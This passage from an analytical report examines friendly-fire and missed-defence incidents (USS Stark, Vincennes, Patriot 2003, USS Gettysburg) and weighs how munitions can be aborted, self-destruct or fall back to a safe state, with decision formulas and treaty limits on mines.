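| 21:01 | A radar operator began tracking the jet continuously |
| 21:03 | With the jet 80 km away, an operator asked to send a standard radio warning, and the tactical action officer replied "No, wait" |
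| 21:05 | At 60 km the jet turned towards the ship, and nobody in the operations room noticed |
| 21:07 | The jet fired its first missile; a lookout reported a bright light on the horizon, which the crew took for a surface contact |
| 21:08 | The jet fired its second missile; the crew sent two radio warnings and armed the chaff launchers |
| 21:09 | The first missile hit, and the second followed 20 to 30 seconds later |

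Stark's crew had good information about the jet. Another American ship, USS Coontz, had been reporting by radio that the jet was flying a "ship attack profile", and Stark's own radar tracked it for the last eight minutes. The tactical action officer expected it to fly past. He had about four minutes to respond after it turned and about two after the first launch.

The crew had less warning of the missiles themselves. According to a 1988 analysis from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association, neither operator of the ship's electronic warfare system saw a missile warning. The main operator had switched off the audible alarm because, he said, it went off too easily and distracted him.

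The captain, Glenn Brindel, said afterwards that he kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might fire on harmless aircraft. He believed in holding fire when in doubt. But the U.S. Navy investigators found that the gun was in stand-by throughout the attack and that nobody switched it to its manual anti-air mode. In the Naval Institute's timeline, the crew put it into stand-by only at 21:08. The investigators' finding deserves more weight because they held formal hearings with the crew within three weeks of the attack.

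The gun may not have worked well in any mode. It had intermittently failed one of its operability tests, and technicians later traced the fault to a wrongly connected wire in its elevation circuitry. Brindel's combat systems officer had told him that it would work in "battle short", a setting that bypasses protective cut-outs so that equipment keeps running despite a fault. The crew had not fired it for calibration since 22 March, although the schedule called for this monthly. The missiles also approached near the edge of the gun's field of fire, according to the Naval Institute, and the ship never turned to give it a clear shot. It is therefore unclear whether automatic mode would have saved the ship, but the person meant to stand in for automatic fire had left the room, and no one took over his job.

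The first missile's warhead did not explode, which is the outcome a fuze designer would want if a missile hit the wrong ship. Even so, the investigators judged that it did more damage than the second, because it carried its burning propellant deeper into the hull. Small fires kept breaking out for up to 48 hours. Since even an unexploded missile can burn a ship, a point-defence gun has to stop missiles before they hit.

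The crew had some reason to be relaxed. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Iraqi air force had flown 330 such missions in the previous nine months and struck 40 ships, none of them American warships. Iraq was practically an ally, and American commanders in the Gulf were anxious not to shoot down one of its aircraft by mistake. Going by that record, an Iraqi jet on a typical mission had well under a 1 per cent chance of attacking an American warship. At that chance, holding fire would have met the earlier standard for a safe state, which is an expected loss of at most 5 when a hit counts as a loss of 100.

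In the same record, perhaps one mission in eight ended with a hit on some ship, and intelligence officers had warned Stark's crew that Iraqi pilots might attack indiscriminately. Once the jet turned towards Stark, one in eight was the better estimate of the danger, and if anything too low. The crew missed the turn and kept acting as if the danger were negligible.

USS Coontz had faced a similar approach three days earlier. When an Iraqi Mirage came within about 70 kilometres, the ship's crew asked the pilot to identify himself. While they waited, they turned the ship side-on so that its weapons could aim at the aircraft, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned towards the ship, and the crew did not fire. Their preparations would not have harmed a friendly aircraft, and would have saved perhaps a minute against a hostile one. One encounter proves little, because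 the pilot might have flown past anyway, but it shows that a crew can prepare to fight while holding fire.

### Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

After the attack on Stark, the Navy modified its rules of engagement for the Gulf. It had already stated in the old rules that American forces did not intend to absorb a first attack, and in the new ones it stressed that captains need not wait for one. The Navy also relieved Brindel of command, which other captains must have noticed.

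Less than 14 months later, on 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board.

Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft climbing steadily and answering with a civilian transponder code. But one of the crew associated the track with a military code, probably because his equipment was still pointed at Bandar Abbas, which military aircraft also used, and had picked up a reply from there. Others in the operations room reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The captain, Will Rogers, was also fighting Iranian gunboats and believed the aircraft was an F-14 fighter.

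The Navy's investigators, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. They attributed the misreading partly to stress and to "scenario fulfilment", in which people fit new information to what they already expect. Rogers turned the firing key and his crew launched two missiles, so Aegis did not fire by itself.

Rogers had more time than the crew in the opening example, though not much. About seven minutes passed between the aircraft's take-off and the missile launch, and he had known of the track as a possible threat for less than four of them. He first planned to fire at 20 nautical miles (37 kilometres) but waited until the aircraft was about 10 nautical miles away, which gave him roughly another minute and a half.

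He learned nothing useful from the extra time. Most of the ship's radio warnings went out on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive, and the pilots may not have realised that the others were meant for them. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat, so evidence for holding fire was available.

The lessons of Stark probably made Rogers more ready to fire when the airliner approached, but a crew that believed an F-14 was diving at its ship might have fired under the old rules too.

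### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March, and both of its crew died. Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the aircraft did not answer the battery's friend-or-foe signal. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They believed the missile was heading for their own radar, so this was point defence, as on a ship.

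A British inquiry found that the classification criteria were very broad because they were based on many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to use. It also judged that the Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The inquiry treated the launch as the crew's decision and accepted that they had followed their rules for self-defence. It is less clear whether they ordered the shot or let the system fire automatically.

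Within days, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to him. He fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot system, and hit it. Nobody was hurt.

The last shootdown, on 2 April, happened under an arrangement that commanders had improvised after the Tornado shootdown, with the system in automatic mode and the launchers on standby. In automatic mode, the computer engages any track that meets its criteria as soon as a launcher is available, so standby prevented firing only until the launchers were made ready. That evening a Patriot unit displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, possibly because nearby Patriot radars were interfering with one another. An officer ordered the launchers to ready as a precaution. The false track already met the criteria, so the system fired at once, and its missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan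 White.

Coontz's crew could prepare to fire without harming anyone because their ship still needed a separate order to shoot. The Patriot officer thought he was taking the same kind of step, but in automatic mode the system needed no further order. Aegis works in much the same way when an Auto-Special doctrine is active, since turning the key to red can cause the ship to fire on any track that already meets the criteria. Aegis crews rehearse this when they check their doctrine against local traffic, whereas the Patriot crews were using a workaround that was days old.

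Patriot's record in that campaign also includes successes. By the US Army's count, it engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Late on 21 December 2024, Greenwich time, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired SM-2 missiles at two Super Hornet jets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and the second narrowly missed the other. Hours earlier, the carrier's aircraft had struck the Houthis in Yemen, who responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Americans expected.

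The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Gettysburg's watch team believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and that the system showed the two jets as "unknown". The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. This fear was reasonable because the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023.

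The most important fault was in the ship's identification friend or foe equipment, which sends a coded signal and receives replies from aircraft transponders. A correct reply identifies an aircraft as friendly, but a missing reply doesn't show that it is hostile. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes several intermittent faults, including out-of-date displays and replies that the system failed to match with its other tracking data. The watch team did not know that the equipment was malfunctioning.

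This ignorance can change a crew's estimate a great deal. Let *p* be the probability that a track is a missile before anyone checks for a reply, and *s* the chance that a friendly aircraft's reply fails to appear. A missile never replies, so after silence the probability becomes

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*).

Suppose *p*, the probability of a threat before the crew considers the silence, is 0.1. If the crew thinks replies fail one time in a hundred, silence raises that probability to 0.92. If replies actually fail half the time, it should rise only to 0.18. Gettysburg's crew probably took the silence as evidence of a threat, which they would have had good reason to doubt had they known about the fault.

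Other checks were also weak that night. Link 16, the data network that shares positions between ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours in the evening. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land and restored it only shortly before the shots. The early-warning aircraft overhead had a radar fault, and the watch in the operations room was changing over. The crew were unfamiliar with the carrier's routines, having spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group.

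The investigators held the captain responsible for the decision to shoot, so Aegis was probably not firing on its own. Task & Purpose quotes their conclusion that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent", and The Washington Times (2025) reports that "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly. It is unclear how long he had before the first shot.

Accounts of the causes differ on how much the equipment was to blame. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group. The Aviationist says that no mechanical failures contributed, although it also describes the identification fault. The claim about mechanical failures is hard to accept because a Navy officer told The War Zone and other reporters that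 the identification problem went beyond cruisers, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis since the incident.

People were also slow to stop the engagement once it had begun. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed that a supposed missile had friendly markings. Yet the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, according to Air Force Times. The second shot came within about a minute of the first, so Scharre's circuit breaker, a person who stops a weapon after its first mistake, would have had to act in that time to prevent it. Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

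### Why the second missile missed

Press accounts are unclear about how the second jet survived. Its crew saw the missile change course towards them, switched on their afterburners and prepared to eject. They then saw the missile's motor burn out, and it passed one to two plane-lengths behind them. For a Super Hornet that is about 18 to 36 metres, which is consistent with The Aviationist's figure of 100 feet (30 metres). The Washington Times, however, says that the missile "deactivated before impact", and Fox News reported in December 2024 that the Navy was examining whether Gettysburg had switched off the missile's guidance.

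These accounts could all be partly true. An SM-2 normally coasts for some of its flight, so a burnt-out motor does not by itself stop it, though it leaves the missile slower and less able to turn. Near the target, the missile typically homes on the ship's radar energy reflected off the target. The ship's crew could make it miss by switching that radar off, and the aircrew would not have seen them do so. But according to Air Force Times, the aircrew did see the missile explode in the water, which suggests that its warhead was still live and that if anyone deactivated anything, it was probably the guidance.

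The evidence for what the aircrew did is better, because their account comes from the investigation. It would be unwise to cite this miss as proof that a crew can take back a shot.

### Fire that worked

On 30 January 2024, also in the Red Sea, a Houthi missile came within a nautical mile (1.9 kilometres) of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship destroyed it with Phalanx (Ziezulewicz, 2024, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*). At 300 metres a second, the missile would have reached the ship in about six seconds.

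It is unclear which mode Phalanx was in or who allowed it to fire. Automatic mode seems likely, because the crew could hardly have identified the missile and decided to fire in six seconds, but they may have been tracking it for much longer. If Phalanx had not fired, the missile might still have missed, or a decoy might have drawn it away. Even so, the Gravely engagement is the clearest case here in which holding fire at the last layer of defense would have been a serious risk for the crew.

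CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* attributes the loss of three American F-15E jets over Kuwait in March 2026 to Kuwaiti friendly fire. A Kuwaiti pilot was reportedly responsible, so the incident is not evidence about automated defence.

### What the cases can show

Holding fire would not have harmed the crews of Vincennes, Gettysburg or the two Patriot batteries, because none of the tracks they shot at was an attacker. On Stark, holding fire contributed to 37 deaths. The crews did not know at the time whether they were under attack, so the outcome depended mostly on their estimate of *p*, the probability that they were, which was far too low on Stark and far too high in the other cases.

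The evidence a crew needs before firing also depends on whom they might kill by mistake. The table below counts only deaths. In every case, it uses the 37 deaths on Stark as the harm *H* from a successful attack and keeps the earlier assumption that a shot works 70 per cent of the time. It applies the rule for a crew with no second chance, *p* > *W*/(*kH* + *W*).

| Ship | Who might die if the crew fire by mistake | Fire if *p* is above |
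|---|---|---|
| Stark | 1 pilot | 0.04 |
| Gettysburg | 2 aircrew | 0.07 |
| Vincennes | 290 people on an airliner | 0.92 |

By this calculation, Rogers should have held fire unless he was more than 90% sure. The figure for Stark leaves out the political damage from shooting down a near-ally's aircraft, which was a large part of why American crews were so restrained. The threshold for Gettysburg, which seems low enough to justify firing on thin evidence, assumes that the ship was the last line of defence. If later defences would have stopped four missiles in five, the threshold rises to 0.28. In that case, a crew who knew about the identification fault, and therefore put *p* at 0.18, should have held fire.

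In some of these cases, precautions against one error contributed to the other. Fear of shooting down a friendly Iraqi jet helped leave Stark undefended, and the reaction to Stark probably made the crew of Vincennes quicker to fire. Patriot's commanders, in trying to prevent a second wrongful engagement, created the conditions for one. But Coontz's crew guarded against both errors at once by preparing to fire while keeping the decision to fire separate.

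These cases provide little evidence about automation itself. The Patriot shootdown of 2 April is the only one in which a system clearly fired when nobody had intended it to. People decided to fire aboard Vincennes and apparently aboard Gettysburg, and the display on Vincennes was more accurate than the crew's reading of it. An automatic system given the correct altitude might not have fired on the airliner, but one that relied on Gettysburg's faulty identification equipment might have fired just as the captain did.

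We also cannot tell from these cases how often either error occurs, because each case illustrates only one possible outcome, and public records contain almost no examples of the most common one.

| The track was | The crew fired | The crew held fire |
|---|---|---|
| A real attacker | Gravely; Patriot against ballistic missiles | Stark |
| Not an attacker | Vincennes; Gettysburg; two Patriot shootdowns | Coontz; Sides; nearly every other track that a crew has met |

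Patriot's 2003 campaign shows why the missing numbers matter. Of its eleven known engagements, nine were of missiles and two were of friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent were wrongful. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that campaign, and Patriot wrongly shot down an aircraft in about 0.005 per cent of them. The first figure covers only the occasions when crews fired, and the second includes many flights that no Patriot crew had to judge. The useful figure is the share of doubtful tracks at which crews fired wrongly, but calculating it requires a count of the doubtful tracks at which they correctly held fire. The repository of failures and near misses in the draft Senate bill would help only if crews also reported their correct decisions to hold fire.

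## What can be done with a munition after release

Whether a munition can reach any kind of safe state after release depends on its guidance, how far it still has to fly and what lies beneath it. A captain who realises a few seconds after firing that the target is an airliner will want to stop the missile, but the miss by Gettysburg's second missile does not show that a missile can be stopped after launch.

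A missile cannot brake to a halt as a car can, so its energy, fuel and explosive have to end up somewhere. A 50-kilogram missile at 250 metres a second has about 1.6 megajoules of kinetic energy, 1.7 times as much as the two-tonne car on the motorway. Its explosive usually holds far more energy. At about 4.2 megajoules per kilogram, a 5-kilogram charge of TNT would release 21 megajoules. An abort can move the impact to a place where it does less harm, and some aborts can also keep the warhead from exploding. Neither makes the missile harmless. The Exocet that hit Stark without exploding still set the ship on fire.

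### Which munitions a crew can call off

Once gunners fire an unguided shell, they cannot change where it will land. If the shell takes a minute to fly 20 kilometres and a bus drives into the target area after ten seconds, they can hold back the next shell but cannot stop or divert the one in flight.

A fire-and-forget missile steers itself and has no command link, so its crew cannot call it off after launch. Lockheed Martin, one of the makers of the shoulder-fired Javelin anti-tank missile, says that Javelin guides itself "without external commands or target designation". The company says the gunner places a cursor over the target, the missile locks on before launch, and the gunner can then take cover or reload. Doing without a command link protects the gunner, who would be exposed to return fire for the whole flight if they had to guide the missile.

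Some missiles need guidance from the launcher until they hit. In *Cleared hot*, a US Air Force account of drone strikes, Thompson describes how a sensor operator keeps a laser on the target while a Hellfire missile homes in on it. An officer told Thompson that crews can stop an attack after the order to strike. If the missile is still on the drone, they hold fire. If it is in flight, the sensor operator moves the laser to an area with no risk of collateral damage, and the missile follows it.

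Diverting the missile to empty ground is a real abort, similar to a car looking for a hard shoulder. The missile must still be able to reach that ground, so a careful crew would choose a spot before firing. Switching the laser off would probably be worse, because the missile would fly on unguided and might land close to where it was already heading. The sensor operator can safely keep guiding the missile until impact, since he or she may be in the United States and faces no return fire.

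A cruise missile with a data link can receive commands from much further away. The US Navy's Tomahawk Block IV can switch in flight to any of 15 alternate targets or to any GPS coordinates, according to the Naval Air Systems Command's page *Tomahawk*. *Modern, mature, powerful*, a page from the missile's maker, RTX, says it can loiter for hours and change course instantly on command. Both pages present retargeting mainly as a way to hit something else, but sending the missile to coordinates in an empty stretch of sea would abort the attack, provided it has enough fuel to get there.

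A loitering munition circles over an area, looks for a target and dives into it. *HAROP* (2025), a brochure from Israel Aerospace Industries, says a remote operator supervises the Harop, which can fly for nine hours and "may be aborted if required". ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020) reports AeroVironment's claim that operators of its smaller Switchblade can "wave off" an attack within seconds of impact and then attack again on command. These are sales claims, and public records of how often a wave-off has worked in combat are hard to find.

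A loitering munition that breaks off its dive gives its crew a second chance to decide, which is *r* in the earlier formula for holding fire. If the operator aborts a Harop's dive three hours into its flight, the crew may have almost six more hours to look at the target again. The drone that circled above the truck also gave its crew time to look again, but it could go home and land with its missile locked. The Harop's warhead is built into its body. Unless such a munition can land, it must crash, dive into something or destroy itself when its fuel runs out.

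### When the order cannot get through

An abort order can reach a munition only over a working link. IAI advertises the Harop as immune to satellite-navigation jamming, but abort orders travel over a separate link, which an enemy can also try to jam. The newest Switchblades keep the wave-off feature and add software that recognises people, vehicles and boats even where communications are poor, according to ASDNews' *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munition* (2025). Such software is most useful where the link is weak, which is also where an abort order is least likely to arrive.

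Designers must decide what a munition does if it loses its link to the operator during a dive. Breaking off the attack is safer for bystanders, but it lets an enemy defeat the weapon with a jammer. If the munition continues instead, jamming won't protect the enemy, but the operator can't abort the attack just when someone is interfering with the weapon. Scharre's distinction between fail-safe and fail-deadly weapons applies here, although a munition that breaks off still has to come down somewhere.

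Crews can also set a fallback before release. Brimstone, an air-launched missile, has both a mode that combines laser and radar guidance and a fire-and-forget mode for attacking several targets at once, according to MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2025). The crew's choice of mode probably also determines whether anyone can steer the missile away later. Before launching the fire-and-forget version, operators enter data that include the target's position and the points at which the missile starts searching, stops searching and self-destructs, according to a briefing from the Precision Strike Association (2006), a defence-industry group.

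If this missile finds no target in its search area, it can destroy itself after leaving the area. That is a sensible fallback for a missile that has flown too far, but it doesn't prevent misidentification inside the area. If the missile mistakes a tractor there for a tank, it will attack, because it has crossed no limit that would trigger self-destruction. The American rule on terminating engagements has the same weakness.

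### How late an abort can be

Even with a perfect link, an order to abort can come too late. Suppose a missile flies at *v* = 250 metres a second and can turn at *a* = 5 g, or about 49 metres per second squared. People need *t* = 15 seconds to notice a problem, decide to abort and send the order, and the missile must then miss its original aim point by *m* = 200 metres. These values do not describe any real missile.

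In 15 seconds the missile covers 3.75 kilometres. Moving 200 metres sideways takes it roughly √(2*m*/*a*), or 2.9 seconds, during which it covers another 0.7 kilometres. The doubt must therefore arise at a distance from the target of at least

*d* = *v*(*t* + √(2*m*/*a*)),

which is about 4.5 kilometres, or 18 seconds before impact.

Most of that distance comes from the time the crew needs. Cutting that time from 15 seconds to 5 would shorten *d* by 2.5 kilometres, while a missile that could turn twice as hard would shorten it by only 0.2 kilometres. The table shows how much of a flight the 18 seconds take up.

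| Distance to the target at launch | Flight time at 250 m/s | When a doubt can still lead to a successful abort |
|---|---|---|
| 4 km | 16 s | Never |
| 8 km | 32 s | In the first 14 seconds |
| 40 km | 2 min 40 s | In the first 2 min 22 s |
| 1,600 km | 1 h 47 min | At any time except the last 18 seconds |

The first row matches Javelin's maximum range in most conditions. At the speed in the example, a command link would not help its gunner, because the missile's flight would end before the gunner could use the link. The last row is close to the range RTX gives for Tomahawk.

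A long flight helps only if someone gets new information about the target during it. Doubts often arise late because a camera on the missile shows more detail as it gets closer. If the crew cannot tell a bus from a missile launcher until the missile is 3 kilometres away, they have 12 seconds before impact, which on these assumptions is too late however long the flight. A drone or an observer near the target can provide that information earlier.

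A person who is already guiding the missile can react much faster. Thompson describes a crew counting down the last ten seconds before impact. If the sensor operator needs 3 seconds to hear the order and move the laser, diverting the missile in the example takes about 6 seconds in all, so an abort would still work early in the countdown. An order that takes effect 2 seconds before impact would move the point of impact by about 100 metres. One that takes effect 1 second before impact would move it by about 25 metres, which may be too little to save people near the target.

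By the same reasoning, the claim that Switchblade can break off within seconds of impact is physically plausible. A loitering munition that dives at 50 metres a second and can pull out at 2 g has a turning radius of about 130 metres. If the operator takes 3 seconds to react, the abort has to begin roughly 280 metres from the target, 5 to 6 seconds before impact. A slow munition needs almost as many seconds of warning as a fast one, but its camera is far closer to the target when the operator makes the final decision, so the operator probably sees more.

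### Why a working abort makes it easier to fire

A reliable abort also changes how sure a crew should be before firing. Let *b* be the chance that, after firing at an airliner, the crew discovers the mistake and diverts the missile in time. Assume that it never aborts a shot at a real attacker. The expected harm of a wrongful engagement falls from *W* to (1 − *b*)*W*, and the rule for a ship with no second chance to fire becomes

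*p* > (1 − *b*)*W* / (*kH* + (1 − *b*)*W*).

With the earlier invented values (*H* = 100, *W* = 30, *k* = 0.7), the threshold is 0.30 without an abort, 0.18 if *b* is 0.5 and 0.04 if *b* is 0.9. A crew that could nearly always abort a mistaken shot would be right to fire on weak evidence. But if it believed *b* was 0.9 when it was actually zero, it would fire at many tracks it should have left alone. This is a good reason to test aborts before commanders rely on them.

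For a ship under attack, *b* is often close to zero. If the crew fires a 1,000-metre-a-second interceptor at an object 6 kilometres away and closing at 300 metres a second, the two meet in less than 5 seconds. The crew has almost no time to discover a mistake, and if the object is a missile, an unnecessary abort gives up a shot that might have saved the ship. Aborts are more useful in planned strikes, where the flight is longer and the target is usually less of a threat to the crew. A crew that can still steer the missile away during such a flight is probably still bound by the legal duty to cancel an attack, but a Javelin gunner cannot redirect the missile after launch.

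### Rounds that destroy themselves

Nobody can steer a bullet after it is fired, so some guns use rounds that destroy themselves if they miss. The US Army needed such rounds when it adapted Phalanx, a naval gun, to defend bases on land against rockets and mortars. At sea, most rounds that miss fall into the water, but near a base they may fall on a town. Raytheon warned in a briefing on the land version that the standard naval rounds "could be lethal". The land version fires a 20-millimetre round called the M940, which self-destructs if it does not hit a target, according to Northrop Grumman's *20x102mm Full Ammo Suite Product Brochure* (2023).

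The method is attractive because it needs no link, camera or decision. The round breaks into many lighter pieces, which slow down faster in the air than an intact shell would. But the pieces still fall to the ground, as do the remains of any rocket or mortar bomb the gun has hit.

Some rounds will also fail to self-destruct. A briefing from the NDIA (2006), a defence-industry association, gives up to 400 rounds per engagement, or about five seconds of fire. If one round in a thousand failed, 100 engagements of that size would leave around 40 unexploded shells in the surrounding area, and if one in a hundred failed, 400. Raytheon's briefing says that the M940 "eliminates collateral damage", while a Raytheon brochure says only that self-destructing rounds "virtually" eliminate it. The brochure's claim is easier to believe, though its accuracy depends on the failure rate and on who lives nearby.

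Self-destruct limits the harm only from rounds that miss. If a round hits a friendly helicopter, it has worked as designed, and the harm *W* is not reduced. To prevent that error, the land version of Phalanx relies on the no-fire sectors and the human check that Scharre described.

### Why flight termination needs empty ground

At test ranges, safety staff track each missile, and if it strays towards the edge of the permitted area, they send a command that cuts its thrust or sets off small charges to break it up. Some newer systems compare the missile's position with preset limits and end the flight automatically.

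When a missile is broken up in flight, its pieces keep its speed. If the missile in the example broke up 1 kilometre above the ground, its pieces would take about 14 seconds to fall and could land 3.6 kilometres further on. Air resistance would shorten that distance for light pieces, but much less for a heavy motor casing. Staff therefore clear people, ships and aircraft from the danger area before a launch.

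The first Ariane 5, whose two guidance units failed together in 1996, shows how much depends on that precaution. It broke up and destroyed itself about 40 seconds after lift-off, scattering debris over roughly 12 square kilometres of swamp and savannah near the launch site. Nobody was hurt because the area was empty. The same debris could have killed many people if it had fallen on a city, even though the termination system had worked.

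Armies can seldom clear a battlefield in this way, and an enemy may be able to jam or imitate the destruct command. Encryption makes imitation difficult but doesn't prevent jamming. Test missiles often carry the termination equipment where the warhead would go, so a combat version may have no room for it. The method suits a commander who can fire over open sea or desert, where *W* is already low.

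### The 1907 rules for mines and torpedoes

States have required some munitions to become harmless for more than a century. The Hague Convention VIII of 1907, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, covers naval mines that explode on contact and torpedoes. Article 1 forbids three things:

- unanchored mines that do not become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them
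- anchored mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose
- torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their target.

Each rule relies on an event that a simple mechanism can detect without having to recognise a ship. A clock can measure the hour, a switch can respond when the mooring cable stops pulling, and a torpedo can sink at the end of its run. A mine whose cable breaks has left the place its users chose for it, much as a car can leave its operational design domain, and it has to respond without human input. The convention therefore required something like a fail-safe design decades before the software that makes target recognition so difficult.

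In a current of half a metre a second, a floating mine drifts 1.8 kilometres in the hour before the deadline and may meet a merchant ship on the way. An anchored mine that stays in place can remain live. Under the convention, states need only do their utmost to make such mines harmless within a limited time and, once the military situation allows, warn shipping about any they no longer watch.

The treaty also had large gaps. States without suitable mines promised to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline, and the rules applied in a war only if every party to the war had joined the treaty. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the treaty's history, concludes that it has never strictly applied in any war. The treaty also effectively excludes modern influence mines, which react to a ship without touching it. The article nevertheless finds that the treaty influenced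 customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their practice. The treaty is therefore better evidence of what states thought designers could achieve than of how mines behaved in war.

### The 30-day and 120-day limits

*Amended Protocol II* (1996), a later treaty whose text is published by the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS), sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery or rockets scatter from a distance. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it when a component such as a battery is irreversibly exhausted. With both features, no more than one activated mine in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days.

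If exactly 10 per cent of the mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up may fail in only 1 per cent of those, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The calculation resembles the one for the two locks on a fuze, but a shared component is less of a worry in the mine. A dead battery may stop the self-destruct mechanism from working, but it also stops the mine from detecting anyone, so the back-up still succeeds.

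For 10,000 mines, the limits allow up to 1,000 to remain unexploded after 30 days and up to 10 to still work after 120 days. Between those two points, anywhere from 10 to 1,000 may still work. A mine that no longer works still contains its explosive, which may go off if somebody burns it or takes it apart.

The numerical limits do not cover scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need an effective self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible". States could also postpone compliance for older anti-personnel mines by up to nine years. Besides these mechanisms, the protocol requires armed forces to record where they scatter mines, to warn in advance of any scattering that may affect civilians unless circumstances prevent it, and to clear mines after the fighting.

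### How often mines fail to destroy themselves

Estimates of how often American mines fail to self-destruct differ by a factor of several hundred. In 2002 the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that the Department of Defense office responsible for mines claimed to have tested almost 67,000 self-destructing mines over 14 years, with none remaining live afterwards. The office put the reliability of self-destruct at 99.99 per cent. According to the Army's 1998 field manual, however, 2 to 5 per cent of scatterable mines failed to self-destruct.

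Evidence from the 1991 Gulf War fits the manual better. American forces reported using about 118,000 of these mines. At the official rate, about 12 should have failed. CMS, a contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the battlefield in Kuwait, reported finding 1,977. That is 1.7 per cent of all the mines used, and the other sectors may have held more.

The Department of Defense questioned the contractor's data, with some reason. CMS reported 746 duds of one artillery-fired type, although American forces said they had fired only 432 of them. But even without the artillery-fired mines, CMS found 1,046 duds among the roughly 117,000 mines that aircraft had dropped. That is 0.9 per cent, about 90 times the official rate.

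The U.S. Department of Defense (2004) also objected that the GAO's draft confused mines with other unexploded ordnance and so exaggerated the mines' failure rate. That objection does not explain the count of 1,977, because CMS listed mines separately from the roughly 118,000 other submunitions (small bombs that a larger one scatters) it found. The clearance teams may still have misidentified some objects, or American forces may have used more mines than they recorded. The GAO noted that the department offered no alternative data.

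Tests after the war also found problems. In an Army study from July 2000, dud rates for one artillery-fired anti-tank mine were over 7 per cent with short-duration fuzes and over 10 per cent with long-duration ones. In a test of another system, Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed, but 24 of those had never armed and only one was a dud that could have exploded. A dud rate is therefore a poor measure of danger unless the testers also report how many of the duds could still explode.

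Self-destruct mechanisms are also validated only for certain conditions, and a battlefield may fall outside them. Army manuals warn that self-destructing mines become less reliable on sand, snow, slopes and hard surfaces. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm*, a 1993 report on submunitions, cites a 23 per cent dud rate for rockets that testers had cooled to −25 °F (−32 °C). The Army had not retested the rockets at temperatures like those of the war, so nobody knew whether the dud rate in the desert was higher or lower.

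Duds also endangered the side that had dropped them. American services attributed 80 of their own casualties in the Gulf War, including 22 deaths, to unexploded American cluster submunitions. They attributed none to American mines, although the two were often confused in the records. Seven Army engineers died while clearing such submunitions from an Iraqi airfield. For one type of air-dropped mine, disposal procedures called for waiting 22 days and then, normally, destroying any duds from a distance. The wait was the longest self-destruct setting, 15 days, plus a margin of about half that.

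The air-dropped anti-personnel mines show how lenient the 10 per cent limit is. American forces used 27,535 of them, and CMS found 841 unexploded, or 3 per cent. The protocol did not yet exist, but on that count alone the mines would have met its 30-day limit. Its 120-day limit would have allowed 27 to remain in working order, and the GAO's figures don't show how many of the 841 still worked. CMS's teams treated all 841 as dangerous. Some team members thought they had seen duds of this kind explode without any obvious trigger more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the desert heat.

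## Which classes of weapon can have a fallback state

Four questions help to decide whether a weapon can fall back to a safe state:

1. Does ceasing remove the main hazard?
2. Is there time to reach the fallback?
3. Can the system stay there until help comes?
4. Does something else cover the task in the meantime?

The main hazard is the greatest danger in the whole situation, wherever it comes from. If only danger from the weapon counted, a ship's gun that held fire during a missile attack would pass the first test. To have a fallback, a weapon needs to pass the second and third tests and either the first or the fourth. Passing the fourth can make up for failing the first because another defence may stop the missile. A robotaxi beside an empty hard shoulder passes the first three, and the fourth hardly matters because its passengers can call another taxi.

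In the table, a fallback is "real" if the weapon normally passes, "conditional" if passing depends on things its users can check or arrange beforehand, and "none" if it normally fails. No standard or treaty sorts weapons this way. The ratings are this report's own, based on the evidence for each class, and someone who weighed that evidence differently could change several of them.

| Weapon | Does ceasing remove the main hazard? | Is there time? | Can it stay there? | Is the task covered? | Fallback | What would change the verdict |
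|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drone before release | Usually | Yes, often hours | Yes, once it lands | Seldom necessary | Real | Troops under fire who need the strike |
| Sentry gun | On an unoccupied line | Yes | On an unoccupied line | By patrols, if they are near | Conditional | People close behind the gun (none) |
| Loitering munition in flight | While it searches | Until late in the dive, if the link works | Until its fuel runs out | Seldom necessary | Conditional | The ability to land (real) |
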